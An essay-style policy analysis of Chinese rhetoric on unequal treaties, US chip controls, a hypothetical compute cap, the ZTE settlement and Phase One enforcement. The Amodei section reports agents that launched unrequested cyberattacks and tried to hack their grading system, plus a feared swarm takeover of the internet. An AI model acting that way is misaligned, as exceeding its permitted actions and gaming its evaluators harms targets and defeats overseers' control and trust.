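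The post got nearly 2 million likes, according to *State Media's Masterful Memes on the Alaska Summit* (Louthan). More than 160,000 people liked the top comment, which said that the world was still the same after 120 years but China was not. The dates encouraged the comparison because 1901 and 2021 are both *xinchou* years in the traditional Chinese calendar, which runs in sixty-year cycles. *Reflections on the Xin Chou Treaty of 1901* (Fong and Lam, 2021), published in China Daily's Hong Kong edition, explains that the protocol is usually called the Xinchou Treaty in Chinese.

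In this case, a party newspaper was addressing the Chinese public. Louthan uses the term "unequal treaties" to explain the post, but it doesn't appear in the caption and comments he translates. Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site, reports that the picture carried a quotation from Yang. China had signed nothing in Anchorage, and *People's Daily* made the comparison to show that China no longer had to, not to accuse the United States of imposing a new treaty.

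Some people in state media were uneasy about the comparison. A commentator for CGTN (2021), the state broadcaster's international channel, called the protocol humiliating but was "quite reluctant" to set the photographs side by side because, in the commentator's view, today's China was nothing like the decaying Qing empire.

Weibo users had made a similar comparison almost three years before *People's Daily* did, pairing the 1901 photograph with one of Chinese trade negotiators meeting members of the US Congress in May 2018. According to Al Majalla's *A Tale of Two Photos*, they enjoyed seeing that the Chinese side now looked younger than the Americans, whereas in 1901 elderly Qing officials had faced younger foreigners.

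The same history can also make the public feel better about cooperation. *Chinamaxxing and the “Kill Line”* (Koetse, 2026) reports that when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Chinese social media paid more attention to the welcome than to the talks. Users shared a picture of American service members cleaning the red carpet on their hands and knees, and one popular account predicted that people would remember the scene for decades. Many saw the reception as recognition that China had regained its proper status. Such respect may give a leader more room to compromise on substance, although one state visit can't show how much.

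### Korea in place of the Qing

During the 2025 tariff dispute, Chinese officials mostly invoked the Korean War rather than the unequal treaties, even though those treaties had taken away China's control of its own tariffs.

In April 2025, President Trump raised American tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised its tariffs on American goods to 125%. The *People's Daily* account on WeChat, China's main messaging platform, published footage of Mao Zedong from the war years, with slogans about fighting until complete victory. Another party publication compared the new tariff list to the Battle of Triangle Hill, fought in Korea in 1952. The Diplomat's *How WeChat Users Perceive the China-US Trade War* (2025) reports both examples. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning posted a 1953 speech in which Mao Zedong vowed that China would "never yield", according to What's on Weibo.

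Later that month the ministry released a video, narrated in English with Chinese subtitles, which promised that China "won't kneel down" and urged other countries to resist American "hegemony". Its examples of American bullying were fairly recent and mostly involved other countries. *China sends stern video message to Trump on trade war* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they included the troubles of the companies Toshiba and Alstom and the long stagnation of Japan's economy. *China Uses Korean War References, AI Memes to Counter Trump's Criticism* (Arise News) reports that the video also showed the signing of the Korean armistice. Korea suited this message better than the Opium Wars because the new Communist state had fought the United States to a stalemate there.

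Ordinary users were often more practical. The most common questions on WeChat included who would win and whether the tariffs would affect the person asking. One group of shoppers discussed how more expensive American soybeans would affect the price of pork. Public opinion about a chip deal might be similar, with some people thinking about national honour and many about their jobs.

On 8 May the Commerce Ministry said that China would not reach a deal by "sacrificing its principle" (Song, 2025, *China will not sacrifice principle to reach deal with US*). By the middle of the month the two governments had agreed on a truce that left American tariffs at 30% and Chinese tariffs at 10%. Each country had cut its rate by 115 percentage points, so Beijing could present the truce as mutual even though Chinese exporters still faced higher tariffs than American ones. The truce was also temporary and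 required no Chinese admission of lower status, which probably made the uneven result easier to accept.

### Where officials leave the phrase out

If Chinese officials used "unequal treaty" for any lopsided agreement, they would have had many recent opportunities, including the trade deals that the United States signed with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025. *Unequal Treaties Revisited* (Ding 2026) compares these deals with the nineteenth-century treaties. Most clauses bind the smaller country. Cambodia promises not to challenge certain American tax measures on exports at the World Trade Organization, and the United States makes almost no matching promise. Cambodia must also act against "unfair practices" by companies that third countries control, a clause that Ding reads as implicitly aimed at countries such as China.

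Ding is a doctoral researcher in Switzerland and doesn't speak for Beijing. China's Commerce Ministry was much milder. *China raises serious concerns over some parts of Malaysia-US trade deal* (Wang Keju, 2025) reports that the ministry welcomed Malaysia's efforts to settle its differences through trade agreements but had "serious concerns" about parts of this one. Officials asked Malaysia to consider its long-term national interests. *China Demands Malaysia, Cambodia Clarify US Trade Deals* (Bloomberg, 2025) reports that they also complained to Cambodia. China wanted cooperation from these two friendly governments, and calling the agreements unequal treaties would have implied that they had behaved like the late Qing.

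Beijing was far harsher about Taiwan, which agreed in January 2026 to invest at least $250 billion in the United States and provide a similar sum in credit guarantees. In return, Washington lowered its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. A spokesman for the mainland's Taiwan Affairs Office called the deal a "sellout pact" and a capitulation to "economic bullying", and accused Taiwan's ruling party of passing off one-way concessions as equal cooperation (Li Shangyi, 2026, *Mainland denounces Taiwan-US trade deal as 'sellout pact'*). Li's February report, *Mainland spokesman* (2026), quotes a second spokesman calling it a "list of tributes". Neither report quotes a spokesman using the phrase "unequal treaty".

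These remarks describe nearly everything that made the old treaties offensive, but they do not call the agreement a treaty. The likely reason is that Beijing regards Taiwan as a province, and using the word would imply that Taiwan was a state.

Chinese state media sometimes come close to the phrase "unequal treaties" by quoting other people. In July 2025, *US tariff talks termed 'one-sided'* (Sarmiento, 2025) cited analysts who thought that Asian governments were making concessions to Washington on an "unequal footing". China Daily also quoted the French economist Olivier Blanchard, who had called the European Union's tariff deal "completely unequal".

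| Date | Speaker and audience | Subject | Literal phrase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1972 | China's UN representative, to a UN committee | Hong Kong and Macau | Yes |
| September 1982 | Deng, to Thatcher | Hong Kong | No |
| March 2021 | *People's Daily*, to Weibo users | Anchorage talks | Not in the translated posts |
| July 2021 | Xi, to the party and the public | Treaties already abolished | Yes |
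| April 2025 | Foreign Ministry, to viewers at home and abroad | US tariffs | Not in the reported remarks |
| November 2025 | Commerce Ministry, to Malaysia | Malaysia's deal with the US | Not in the reported remarks |
| January and February 2026 | Taiwan Affairs Office, to the press | Taiwan's deal with the US | Not in the reported remarks |

Both clear official uses of the phrase concern treaties from before 1949, though the sample is small and English reports may leave out a Chinese expression. For current disputes, officials preferred words such as "bullying" and "hegemony". They also called American controls on AI models and chips "discriminatory" in an April 2025 white paper printed in Zhejiang Daily (2025).

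None of these agreements required the People's Republic to limit itself, so they aren't a perfect guide to the base deal. Judging by the record, if Beijing rejected that deal during negotiations, its spokespeople would probably talk about containment or bullying. The phrase "unequal treaty" seems more likely to come from private users, or from rivals of whichever leader had signed the deal.

### Chinese critics of the narrative

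Chinese writers have challenged this history, and some have faced consequences for it. In January 2006 *Freezing Point*, a weekly supplement of the party-run *China Youth Daily*, published an essay on school textbooks by Yuan Weishi, a historian in Guangzhou. Yuan argued that the textbooks excused the Boxers' violence against foreigners and Chinese Christians. He also thought Qing officials shared the blame for the Second Opium War, because they had given Britain and France pretexts to attack.

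The authorities suspended *Freezing Point* within two weeks. It returned in March without its editor, Li Datong, and with an article rebutting Yuan. Yuan had questioned whether foreigners were responsible for everything that went wrong, without defending the treaties as fair. Officials treated even that question as unacceptable in a party-run newspaper.

After the Anchorage talks, Lau Sai-leung made a related argument in *Apple Daily*, a Hong Kong newspaper that closed three months later under pressure from the authorities. In *A return to the xinchou year* (2021), he pointed out that the Boxers' own campaign to destroy the foreigners had led to the invasion of Beijing and the protocol of 1901.

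During the 2018 trade dispute, Tian Feilong, a law professor at Beihang University in Beijing, argued in *To rise above Trump's trade war* that China should let go of its sense of victimhood now that it was a major power. He accepted that the humiliation was real and that its memory had helped unite the country. But he wrote that the sense of victimhood encouraged thoughts of revenge and made Chinese people suspicious of useful Western ideas. It also frightened other powers into thinking about containing China, so the fear of mistreatment could help bring it about.

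Tian published this in translation in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, which had a different readership from a mainland party newspaper. He himself wrote that when an American delegation arrived in Beijing in May 2018 with a list of trade demands, it felt like the Treaty of Wanghia all over again. China had signed that treaty with the United States in 1844, two years after the Treaty of Nanjing.

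## What Beijing says about limits on Chinese AI

Chinese officials have objected to American limits on their technology for years, and they have settled on a handful of accusations. One statement often contains three or four, so they tend to be hard to tell apart in translation. But they are distinct, and a compute cap that avoided one could still attract another.

### The main charges

The narrowest charge is *discrimination*, that the United States treats China worse than other countries in a similar position. Washington could answer it by applying one rule to every country.

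Chinese officials use *long-arm jurisdiction* (*changbi guanxia*) to describe American rules that bind foreigners abroad, such as the owner of a data centre in Malaysia. They borrowed the term from American lawyers, who use it for a state court's power over defendants who live outside the state. Beijing announced a similar rule of its own in October 2025, under which foreign companies would need its permission to export some products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, but suspended it a month later.

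*Technological monopoly* means that a country or a few companies keep a technology to themselves and use their position to dictate terms to everyone else.

When Chinese officials call a measure *containment* (*ezhi*), they imply that its stated reason, usually security, is a cover for stopping China's rise. The term comes from American Cold War policy towards the Soviet Union. In March 2023, Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of containing, encircling and suppressing China.

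*Hegemony* (*baquan*), the broadest charge, means one power's domination of other countries. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States and China, both worried about the Soviet Union, declared that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region.

Beijing can make all of these complaints without having agreed to anything, because they are about what Washington has done to China. Washington could usually remove the cause by repealing a rule. An unequal treaty is one that China signed, so criticising it also means criticising whoever signed it for China, as Deng recognised when he brought up Li Hongzhang. To remedy it, Beijing has to renegotiate or renounce its own commitment.

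After signing the base deal, Beijing would find even the word "containment" awkward, because a spokesperson who used it would be admitting that the government had agreed to be contained.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Beijing has apparently never had to respond to an official offer of a cap. The closest case is its response to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, who published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for slower AI development.

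Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about a slowdown, which he thought had made little sense in 2023. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he feared this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, he was alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had requested and tried to hack the system grading them. He thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

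His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic promised to do so immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Companies could keep training models throughout but would take enough time to make each one safe.

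Amodei wrote in the essay that slowing AI globally would require Chinese cooperation. But he also asked Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

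The two requests are easier to reconcile for Americans than for the Chinese, because if the United States is further ahead, its companies can slow down without being overtaken. Anthropic had already argued in May that tighter controls on computing power could help democracies secure a commanding lead by 2028, while looser ones could leave China close to the frontier.

The essay is an imperfect test of the base deal. Amodei runs a company and can't negotiate for the United States. He offered China no chips, but the base deal would supply some. He also wanted American companies to slow down, which the base deal would not require.

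### "Cold War playbook"

*Global Times*, a combative state-run tabloid, responded within a day with an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of containment provisions aimed at China, as ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. The editorial also accused Amodei of wanting to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology and shut China out of global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). It argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, an argument that people worried about AI safety might accept.

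Global Times then collected criticism from Chinese experts in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang found it contradictory to want China's help in slowing AI worldwide while trying to slow China. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from Chinese competitors, whose models anyone can download. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said a company gains political importance and a higher valuation when people believe its product will decide the future of civilisation.

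Two days later the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua gave the bluntest version in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, saying of American AI companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." This describes the base deal almost exactly, and a Chinese negotiator could make the point without mentioning the Opium Wars. It doesn't quite describe Amodei's proposal, which would slow American companies as well.

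The Foreign Ministry was milder. On 14 September its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interest. He called on all parties to develop AI openly and inclusively. His reported remarks don't include the words "containment" or "hegemony". Xi was to meet Trump in Washington ten days later, which may explain the restraint. The difference in tone is a reason not to treat a *Global Times* editorial as the government's negotiating position.

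Accounts differ on whether the Commerce Ministry replied to Amodei's essay. Stan reports that the ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. According to *Global Times*, however, the ministry made its statement days before Amodei published. The ministry was defending Chinese developers, whom American security agencies had just accused of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models through distillation. ABC News also connects the ministry's complaint about an American "monopoly of the AI industry" with the distillation dispute. The ministry was therefore probably talking about copying, and its statement is poor evidence of its views on slowing AI down.

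Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told ABC News that Beijing might ask: if the United States wants China to cooperate on the safety of the most advanced AI while restricting its access to the most advanced compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" She added that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it.

The base deal would answer part of Lee's question, because China would get chips in return for its restraint. But it wouldn't remove the chokepoint. Unless the text said otherwise, Washington could stop issuing licences while China remained permanently bound by the cap.

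Amodei said less about cooperation in a second essay, published on 30 November. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) notes that it mentions international coordination only sparingly. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the American lead is too short to allow the years of slowdown that safety would require. He proposes that the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international deal. Chinese critics would find it harder to dismiss this plan as a request that only others slow down, but American companies would have to pause before China had promised anything.

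### The chip statements of November 2026

On 12 November, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about claims that Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought several H200 chips despite American controls. The spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was not aware of the case. Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) reports that she objected to "discriminatory lists of various kinds", a phrase that covers the American lists that restrict suppliers' dealings with certain foreign organisations.

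Five days later Guo condemned the new remote-access rule as "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (Lin, 2026). He also accused Washington of interfering with normal trade between China and other countries, and said China would take necessary steps to protect its interests.

Guo's phrase "economic coercion" could matter more if China ever signed a cap on computing power. The base deal would offer relief from export controls that Beijing already calls coercive, so Chinese critics could say their government had signed under pressure somewhat like the threat behind the unequal treaties.

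He also said that the rule ran counter to the "common understandings" the two governments had reached. Here Beijing was standing by its agreements with Washington and accusing the Americans of breaking them, which is nearly the opposite of denouncing an unequal treaty. This suggests that a Chinese government might worry as much about whether the United States would keep a bargain as about how the bargain looked.

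The base deal would attract some of these charges more easily than others:

| Charge | Recent target | How well it fits the base deal |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | American lists of Chinese organisations | Well, because only China has a cap |
| Long-arm jurisdiction | The remote-access rule | Less well, because China would consent to the inspections |
| Technological monopoly | American complaints about distillation | Less well than it fits a chip ban, because China would get some chips |
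| Containment | Amodei's essay | Very well, because China could never exceed 15 units |
| Hegemony | Amodei's essay | Well, because the United States could grow without limit |
| Unequal treaty | Treaties from before 1949 | Only once China had signed |

### What China asks for instead

China's proposals for governing AI start from a right to develop it. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposes "technological monopolies" and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. A cap on computing power that applied only to China would violate the principle of equal rights.

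China then released the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan calls for more computing infrastructure, help for developing countries, and shared work on testing and managing risks. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation at the same conference. The plan emphasises spreading computing power to more countries and does not commit China to a limit on its own computing power.

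In 2026 Xi called for an AI governance framework among Global South countries and presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI, ABC News reports. At the Asia-Pacific summit it hosted in Shenzhen in November, China announced new cooperation bodies in four fields, including digital technology and cross-border data flows, according to The Paper's *地缘技术｜打造科技-产业外交新模式* (2026). Such proposals give Beijing supporters in the contest over who sets the rules for AI. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) reports that the US State Department drafted a letter warning dozens of countries that they couldn't join both an American-led AI coalition and China's framework.

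"Equal rights" could mean two things in a negotiation. If it means that the same rules apply to everyone, China could accept a ceiling that also bound the United States. If it means an equal chance to catch up, China might object even to a mutual cap if it froze the present gap. The 2023 text doesn't settle which meaning would prevail. China had no particular reason to clarify this, because nobody was offering it a mutual cap.

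Any national ceiling on compute would hinder China's economic plans. In Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says Xi thinks AI can improve a huge number of industries. The government's main AI policy, "AI+", applies it to manufacturing, science and much else. A cap on China's total stock of compute would therefore limit factories and laboratories as well as the few companies training the most powerful models. A cap on very large training runs would not affect most of that activity.

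Sheehan also says American developers tend to judge new events by whether they bring human-level general AI closer, while China's leaders have not organised their thinking around that outcome. If those leaders don't expect a single decisive breakthrough, they have less reason to accept an economic loss to delay one.

### Scientists and labs

Some prominent Chinese scientists do favour shared limits. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches at Tsinghua, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, joined Western researchers in Beijing to sign a statement on red lines for AI. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability.

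So some Chinese scientists, as well as Americans, support using compute as a basis for regulation. The measures Yao and Zhang endorsed differ from the base deal in three respects: the red lines apply to everyone, each government would keep its own register, and crossing a compute threshold would bring scrutiny without stopping a country from acquiring more chips. Their concern about self-improving AI was also very close to the one Amodei raised two and a half years later. Neither scientist speaks for the government, but their support shows that a proposal to limit AI can find Chinese supporters when it doesn't single out China.

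Other experts have been more guarded. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy attached to the Commerce Ministry, told *Global Times* in September that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies needed to coordinate, but he didn't propose a limit. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have analysed Anthropic's idea of a conditional pause, under which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together if each could verify that the others had stopped. They observed that it would work only if both the United States and China took part.

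The mood among Chinese engineers is less favourable, at least towards Anthropic. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, that went viral in September. Liu writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, and he expects AI to do this as well as he does within a year. He said he kept working because other companies would build the same systems and end his career anyway.

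Liu feared that a few companies would control the best AI and leave everyone else with feeble versions. He singled out Anthropic, and said that if it permanently controlled the most advanced AI, that would be like Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Irene Zhang, writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, calls the comparison abhorrent. But she reports that comments on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported Liu, that well-known outlets covered him sympathetically, and that DeepSeek had not asked him to take the post down.

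His complaint was about monopoly and had little to do with national humiliation. He also described an arms race that he disliked but couldn't leave by himself, the problem a mutual limit is supposed to solve. Someone with those views might welcome an agreement that slowed everyone but would almost certainly reject one that left American companies unrestricted.

Zhang finds a different kind of distrust among political analysts in Beijing. They follow the same newsletters and papers as their American counterparts, but they explain American behaviour through company accounts and opinion polls, and they often suspect a coordinated plot against China. When she told a Chinese acquaintance that Amodei sincerely wants democracies to control a very powerful technology, he found the explanation too simple to believe. If she is right, Americans would have trouble persuading the people who advise Chinese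 negotiators that a cap was about safety.

The history of the export controls gives Chinese officials some grounds for suspicion. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces today's American controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of regulating AI through the hardware it needs. Proposals for an agreed cap depend on the same idea. A Chinese official could reasonably see the cap as the next stage of a policy that has so far worked against China.

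### A search for the phrase

None of the quoted objections to American AI policy contains the words "unequal treaty". A search of Chinese coverage from 2026 for *bupingdeng tiaoyue* (不平等条约) together with AI, chips and compute returned nine articles, mostly news and commentary, and none of them used the phrase.

The language of sieges was more common in those articles. A Huxiu article referred to a "compute blockade". A *Global Times* commentary of 12 November praised China for responding to the blockade without building another wall, and the overseas edition of *People's Daily* accused the United States of putting up walls in AI. In an interview with the news site Guancha, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said that the Biden administration had targeted whatever determines the upper limit of China's AI abilities. She expected that further pressure would push Chinese companies towards competing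 through open-source models.

A blockade doesn't need the target country's consent, and the country has to respond with endurance and self-reliance. *疯了！美国又猛推华为一把* (roughly, "Crazy! America gives Huawei another hard push"), a 2026 commentary from the business outlet Huashang Taolüe, even welcomes the remote-access rule. It cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 95% in 2022 to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%. Readers who accept the commentary's argument would see less value in the American chips offered in the base deal.

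The search didn't find the phrase, but this is weak evidence that Chinese writers don't use it. The search tool matched articles by meaning, not exact wording, so it could have missed a passing use. Nine articles are also a small sample of what Chinese people wrote in a year, and censors may have deleted some of the angriest posts. Still, the result makes it less likely that "unequal treaty" is a standard complaint about chip controls.

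The search can't show how Beijing would describe a cap it had signed, because China has signed no such agreement. The lack of results therefore doesn't indicate whether officials would call a signed cap an unequal treaty.

The Chinese writing that most resembles the old complaint about unequal treaties concerns other countries. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (March 2026) examined a draft rule that the US government had withdrawn before issuing it. According to press reports, the rule would have required foreign companies to get approval before buying more than about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Fudan researchers expected that buyers would have to disclose their customers, business plans and even the design of their models, and called this "a largely one-way transparency requirement".

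They also thought American officials might claim the right to enter foreign data centres, inspect the servers and read the operating logs. Washington would increasingly treat these buildings in Europe or Asia as an American "enclave". Elsewhere the researchers suggested that limiting the number and performance of chips could hold competitors in a "long-term follower position" more cheaply than a complete ban.

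The researchers identified three of the five marks of an unequal treaty without using the term: one-way duties, foreign powers on local soil and a fixed lower rank. They worried mostly about inspectors in Europe and South-East Asia, whereas the base deal would send inspectors to China.

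## Foreign monitors and one-way penalties: ZTE and the 2018–2020 trade talks

American monitors have already worked inside one large Chinese company. ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker in Shenzhen, let them in during 2018 because it could hardly survive without American parts. A year later, Chinese trade negotiators refused similar supervision for the whole country. In January 2020 they accepted a milder version with reciprocal wording.

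### The ZTE settlement

In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations of American export rules. BIS let it keep buying American goods on condition that it followed the rules. A year later ZTE disclosed that it had lied to BIS in two letters about disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. It had paid full bonuses to people who took part in illegal sales to Iran, according to *Chinese academics say ZTE case should kill old notion of 'breakable contracts'* (Dai, 2018). In April 2018 BIS banned the company from buying American components for seven years.

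ZTE had 75,000 workers, and the ban would probably have destroyed it. Xi called Trump in May to ask for leniency. Wang Xiangwei's *Xi Jinping's ZTE concession to Donald Trump still haunts Chinese negotiators* (2019) recounts Trump's version of the conversation, in which Xi said he wanted to save the workers' jobs.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* of June 2018, ZTE had to pay $1 billion within 60 days, on top of the $361 million it had paid the year before. It also had to place $400 million in escrow at an American bank for ten years, and would forfeit some or all of that money if it broke the terms. Within 30 days it had to replace its entire board and dismiss everyone ranked senior vice president or above.

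The company also had to accept a "special compliance coordinator" for ten years. BIS would select the coordinator, and only BIS could dismiss them. ZTE would pay the coordinator and a staff of at least six. The coordinator would report equally to ZTE's leaders and to BIS, and would have full access to any employees, records, computer systems and buildings related to compliance. ZTE could object to requests it thought unreasonable, but BIS would make the final decision.

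ZTE agreed to let American officials carry out checks in China on where American goods had ended up. An understanding between the US Commerce Department and China's Commerce Ministry covers such checks, but the settlement exempted those on ZTE's recent transactions. The ministry didn't sign the settlement, so American officials would presumably still have needed Chinese visas. ZTE also gave up its right to challenge the terms in court and had to clear press releases about the case with the American authorities.

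In return, BIS lifted the ban and imposed a new ten-year one, which it suspended but could activate if ZTE broke the rules again. The text describes ZTE as agreeing voluntarily, though the company would probably have had to close otherwise.

Beijing kept some control over documents. ZTE could withhold papers containing Chinese state secrets, but it had to tell BIS how many there were, describe each one, and confirm that it had asked the Chinese government for permission to release them.

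The settlement had at least three of the five marks of an unequal treaty: it followed a threat, nearly all the duties fell on ZTE, and a foreign government's appointee exercised power on Chinese soil. ZTE could not leave early without risking the ban, although its probation had an end date, in June 2028. Unlike an unequal treaty, the settlement bound a company that had broken the law of a country whose goods it wanted to buy, and China itself promised nothing.

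The settlement also did not end US action against ZTE, because it bound only BIS and left other American agencies free to act. In June 2026 the Federal Communications Commission moved to extend an import ban to older ZTE and Huawei equipment, as *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech* (Deng, 2026) reports. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether a promise of chips from the Commerce Department would bind the rest of the US government.

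### Chinese views of the monitors

Several Chinese business academics blamed ZTE. Gao Minghua, who directs a corporate governance centre at Beijing Normal University, told Dai that many Chinese companies have a board and a party branch but lack a "spirit of contract and compliance". He said that countries which take rules seriously punish those who break promises, and he criticised a Chinese way of doing business that relies on private bargains with the authorities. On this view, ZTE deserved the monitors, and other Chinese companies should learn from its punishment.

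By July 2019, the monitors looked more like a bad precedent. Wang Xiangwei wrote that month that Chinese officials had not expected Xi's phone call to complicate the trade talks, but that American demands for enforcement now reminded them of humiliation by Western powers.

Wang Yiwei, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, said China must refuse to have a team like the one at ZTE supervise a trade deal. He said in *China does not deserve to be treated as a 'criminal'* (Tang, 2019) that such a team would be aimed at Chinese sovereignty. "China is not a criminal," he added, and asked why the United States wanted to supervise it.

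These opinions are compatible because Gao was talking about a company that had admitted breaking the law, while Wang Yiwei was talking about a country that had not. But the distinction between company and country is not absolute, since ZTE had state shareholders and BIS required it to report all Chinese government ownership in detail.

### A demand to police the deal alone

The Trump administration began raising tariffs on Chinese goods in July 2018. By April 2019 the two governments seemed close to an agreement, but then they disagreed over how to write it down and enforce it. The fullest account is legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's *The U.S.-China Trade Negotiation* (2020).

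American negotiators wanted a detailed text that committed China's national legislature to change specific laws. Chinese negotiators preferred to act through government regulations, which attract less attention. In early May the Chinese side deleted the promises of legal change from the 150-page draft and sent it back.

One American enforcement proposal would have let the United States impose tariffs if it decided that China had broken the agreement, and barred China from retaliating. Another called for independent organisations to review China's compliance every quarter. Zhang cites a report that a member of the Chinese team felt "humiliated" by this idea.

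Chinese researchers told Tang that letting Washington check China's compliance by itself and then impose tariffs would be one-sided and disrespectful. Washington would accuse China of a violation, rule on the accusation and impose the penalty, while China would give up its usual response of retaliating. Wang Shouwen, a vice-minister of commerce, had asked in March for a mechanism that was "two-way, fair, and equal", under which China could retaliate if the Americans overreacted.

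The United States answered that China had a history of breaking its commitments, so any new ones had to be enforceable, and that asking for this did not threaten China's sovereignty. The argument had some merit. Zhang criticizes the American demands, but she writes that China signed three agreements on intellectual property in the 1990s, greatly improved its laws, and then largely failed to enforce them.

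Beijing also accused the United States of breaking promises, saying it had backtracked three times since early 2018, once by reviving a tariff plan ten days after a joint statement against a trade war. If each government expects the other to cheat, a mechanism that can punish only one of them is hard to defend as neutral, even if the evidence against that one is strong.

### The white paper of June 2019

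The Chinese government complained in a white paper on 2 June 2019, the State Council Information Office's *China's Position on the China-US Economic and Trade Consultations*, that Washington had insisted on "mandatory requirements concerning China's sovereign affairs". It said that negotiators must respect a country's "sovereignty and dignity" and that any agreement must rest on equality and mutual benefit.

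The paper also contained practical demands. The United States had to remove all the tariffs it had added, the amount of American goods China promised to buy had to be realistic, and the text of the agreement had to be balanced. Only the last demand is mainly about appearances, and any exporting country would have asked for the first two.

The white paper doesn't use the words "unequal treaty" or mention the Opium Wars. In it, the government accused Washington of bullying, coercion and long-arm jurisdiction, much as it does now over chips. It also didn't name the American enforcement proposal, although that was one of the main obstacles in the talks, possibly because officials wanted room to accept something like it.

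The historical comparisons came from elsewhere. In May 2018, Martin Wolf, a columnist at the *Financial Times*, called the first American demands a modern version of the "unequal treaties". *Global Times* said the Americans had mistaken China for the country it was in 1840. When Beijing opened 22 areas of the economy wider to foreign investors that June, some Chinese critics called the measures the "22 demands", after Japan's Twenty-One Demands on China in 1915. Beijing had announced these changes itself, without signing a treaty.

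Nationalists also compared Liu He, the vice-premier who led the Chinese negotiators, to Li Hongzhang. Deng Xiaoping had predicted this sort of domestic attack on any leader who gave way over Hong Kong.

### Article 7.4, step by step

On 15 January 2020 the two governments signed a limited agreement that people usually call Phase One. Article 7.4, which IELP Blog's *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* prints and analyses, dealt with enforcement. It works like this:

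1. A government that thinks the other has broken the agreement sends a written complaint, called an appeal, to a special office in the other government. Both sides keep it confidential.
2. The accused government has ten working days to assess the complaint. Officials then try to settle it at successively higher levels, ending with the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice-premier. This takes about two and a half months if nobody delays.
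3. If the top officials fail, the two sides hold quick talks about how to respond to the complainant's losses. If those fail too, the complaining government may suspend one of its own obligations or take another "proportionate" measure that it considers appropriate, such as a tariff.
4. If the accused government believes that the other acted in good faith, it may not retaliate or challenge the measure.
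5. If it believes that the other acted in bad faith, its remedy is to withdraw from the whole agreement, which takes effect 60 days after it gives notice.

No neutral party rules on disputes. The complainant decides whether a breach occurred and how large the penalty should be, and the accused government decides whether the complainant was sincere. By contrast, neutral panels could hear disputes about the terms China accepted when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, even though some of those terms were stricter than those for most members.

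Each sentence of Article 7.4 applies equally to both countries, so Wang Shouwen got the "two-way" mechanism he had asked for. In practice it favoured Washington, because China had made most of the promises. The American government's summary, *China Phase One Agreement* (2020), describes a deal that requires "structural reforms and other changes" in China, plus large purchases of American goods. In the intellectual property chapter, China accepted long lists of duties, while the United States mostly affirmed that its existing law gave equivalent treatment.

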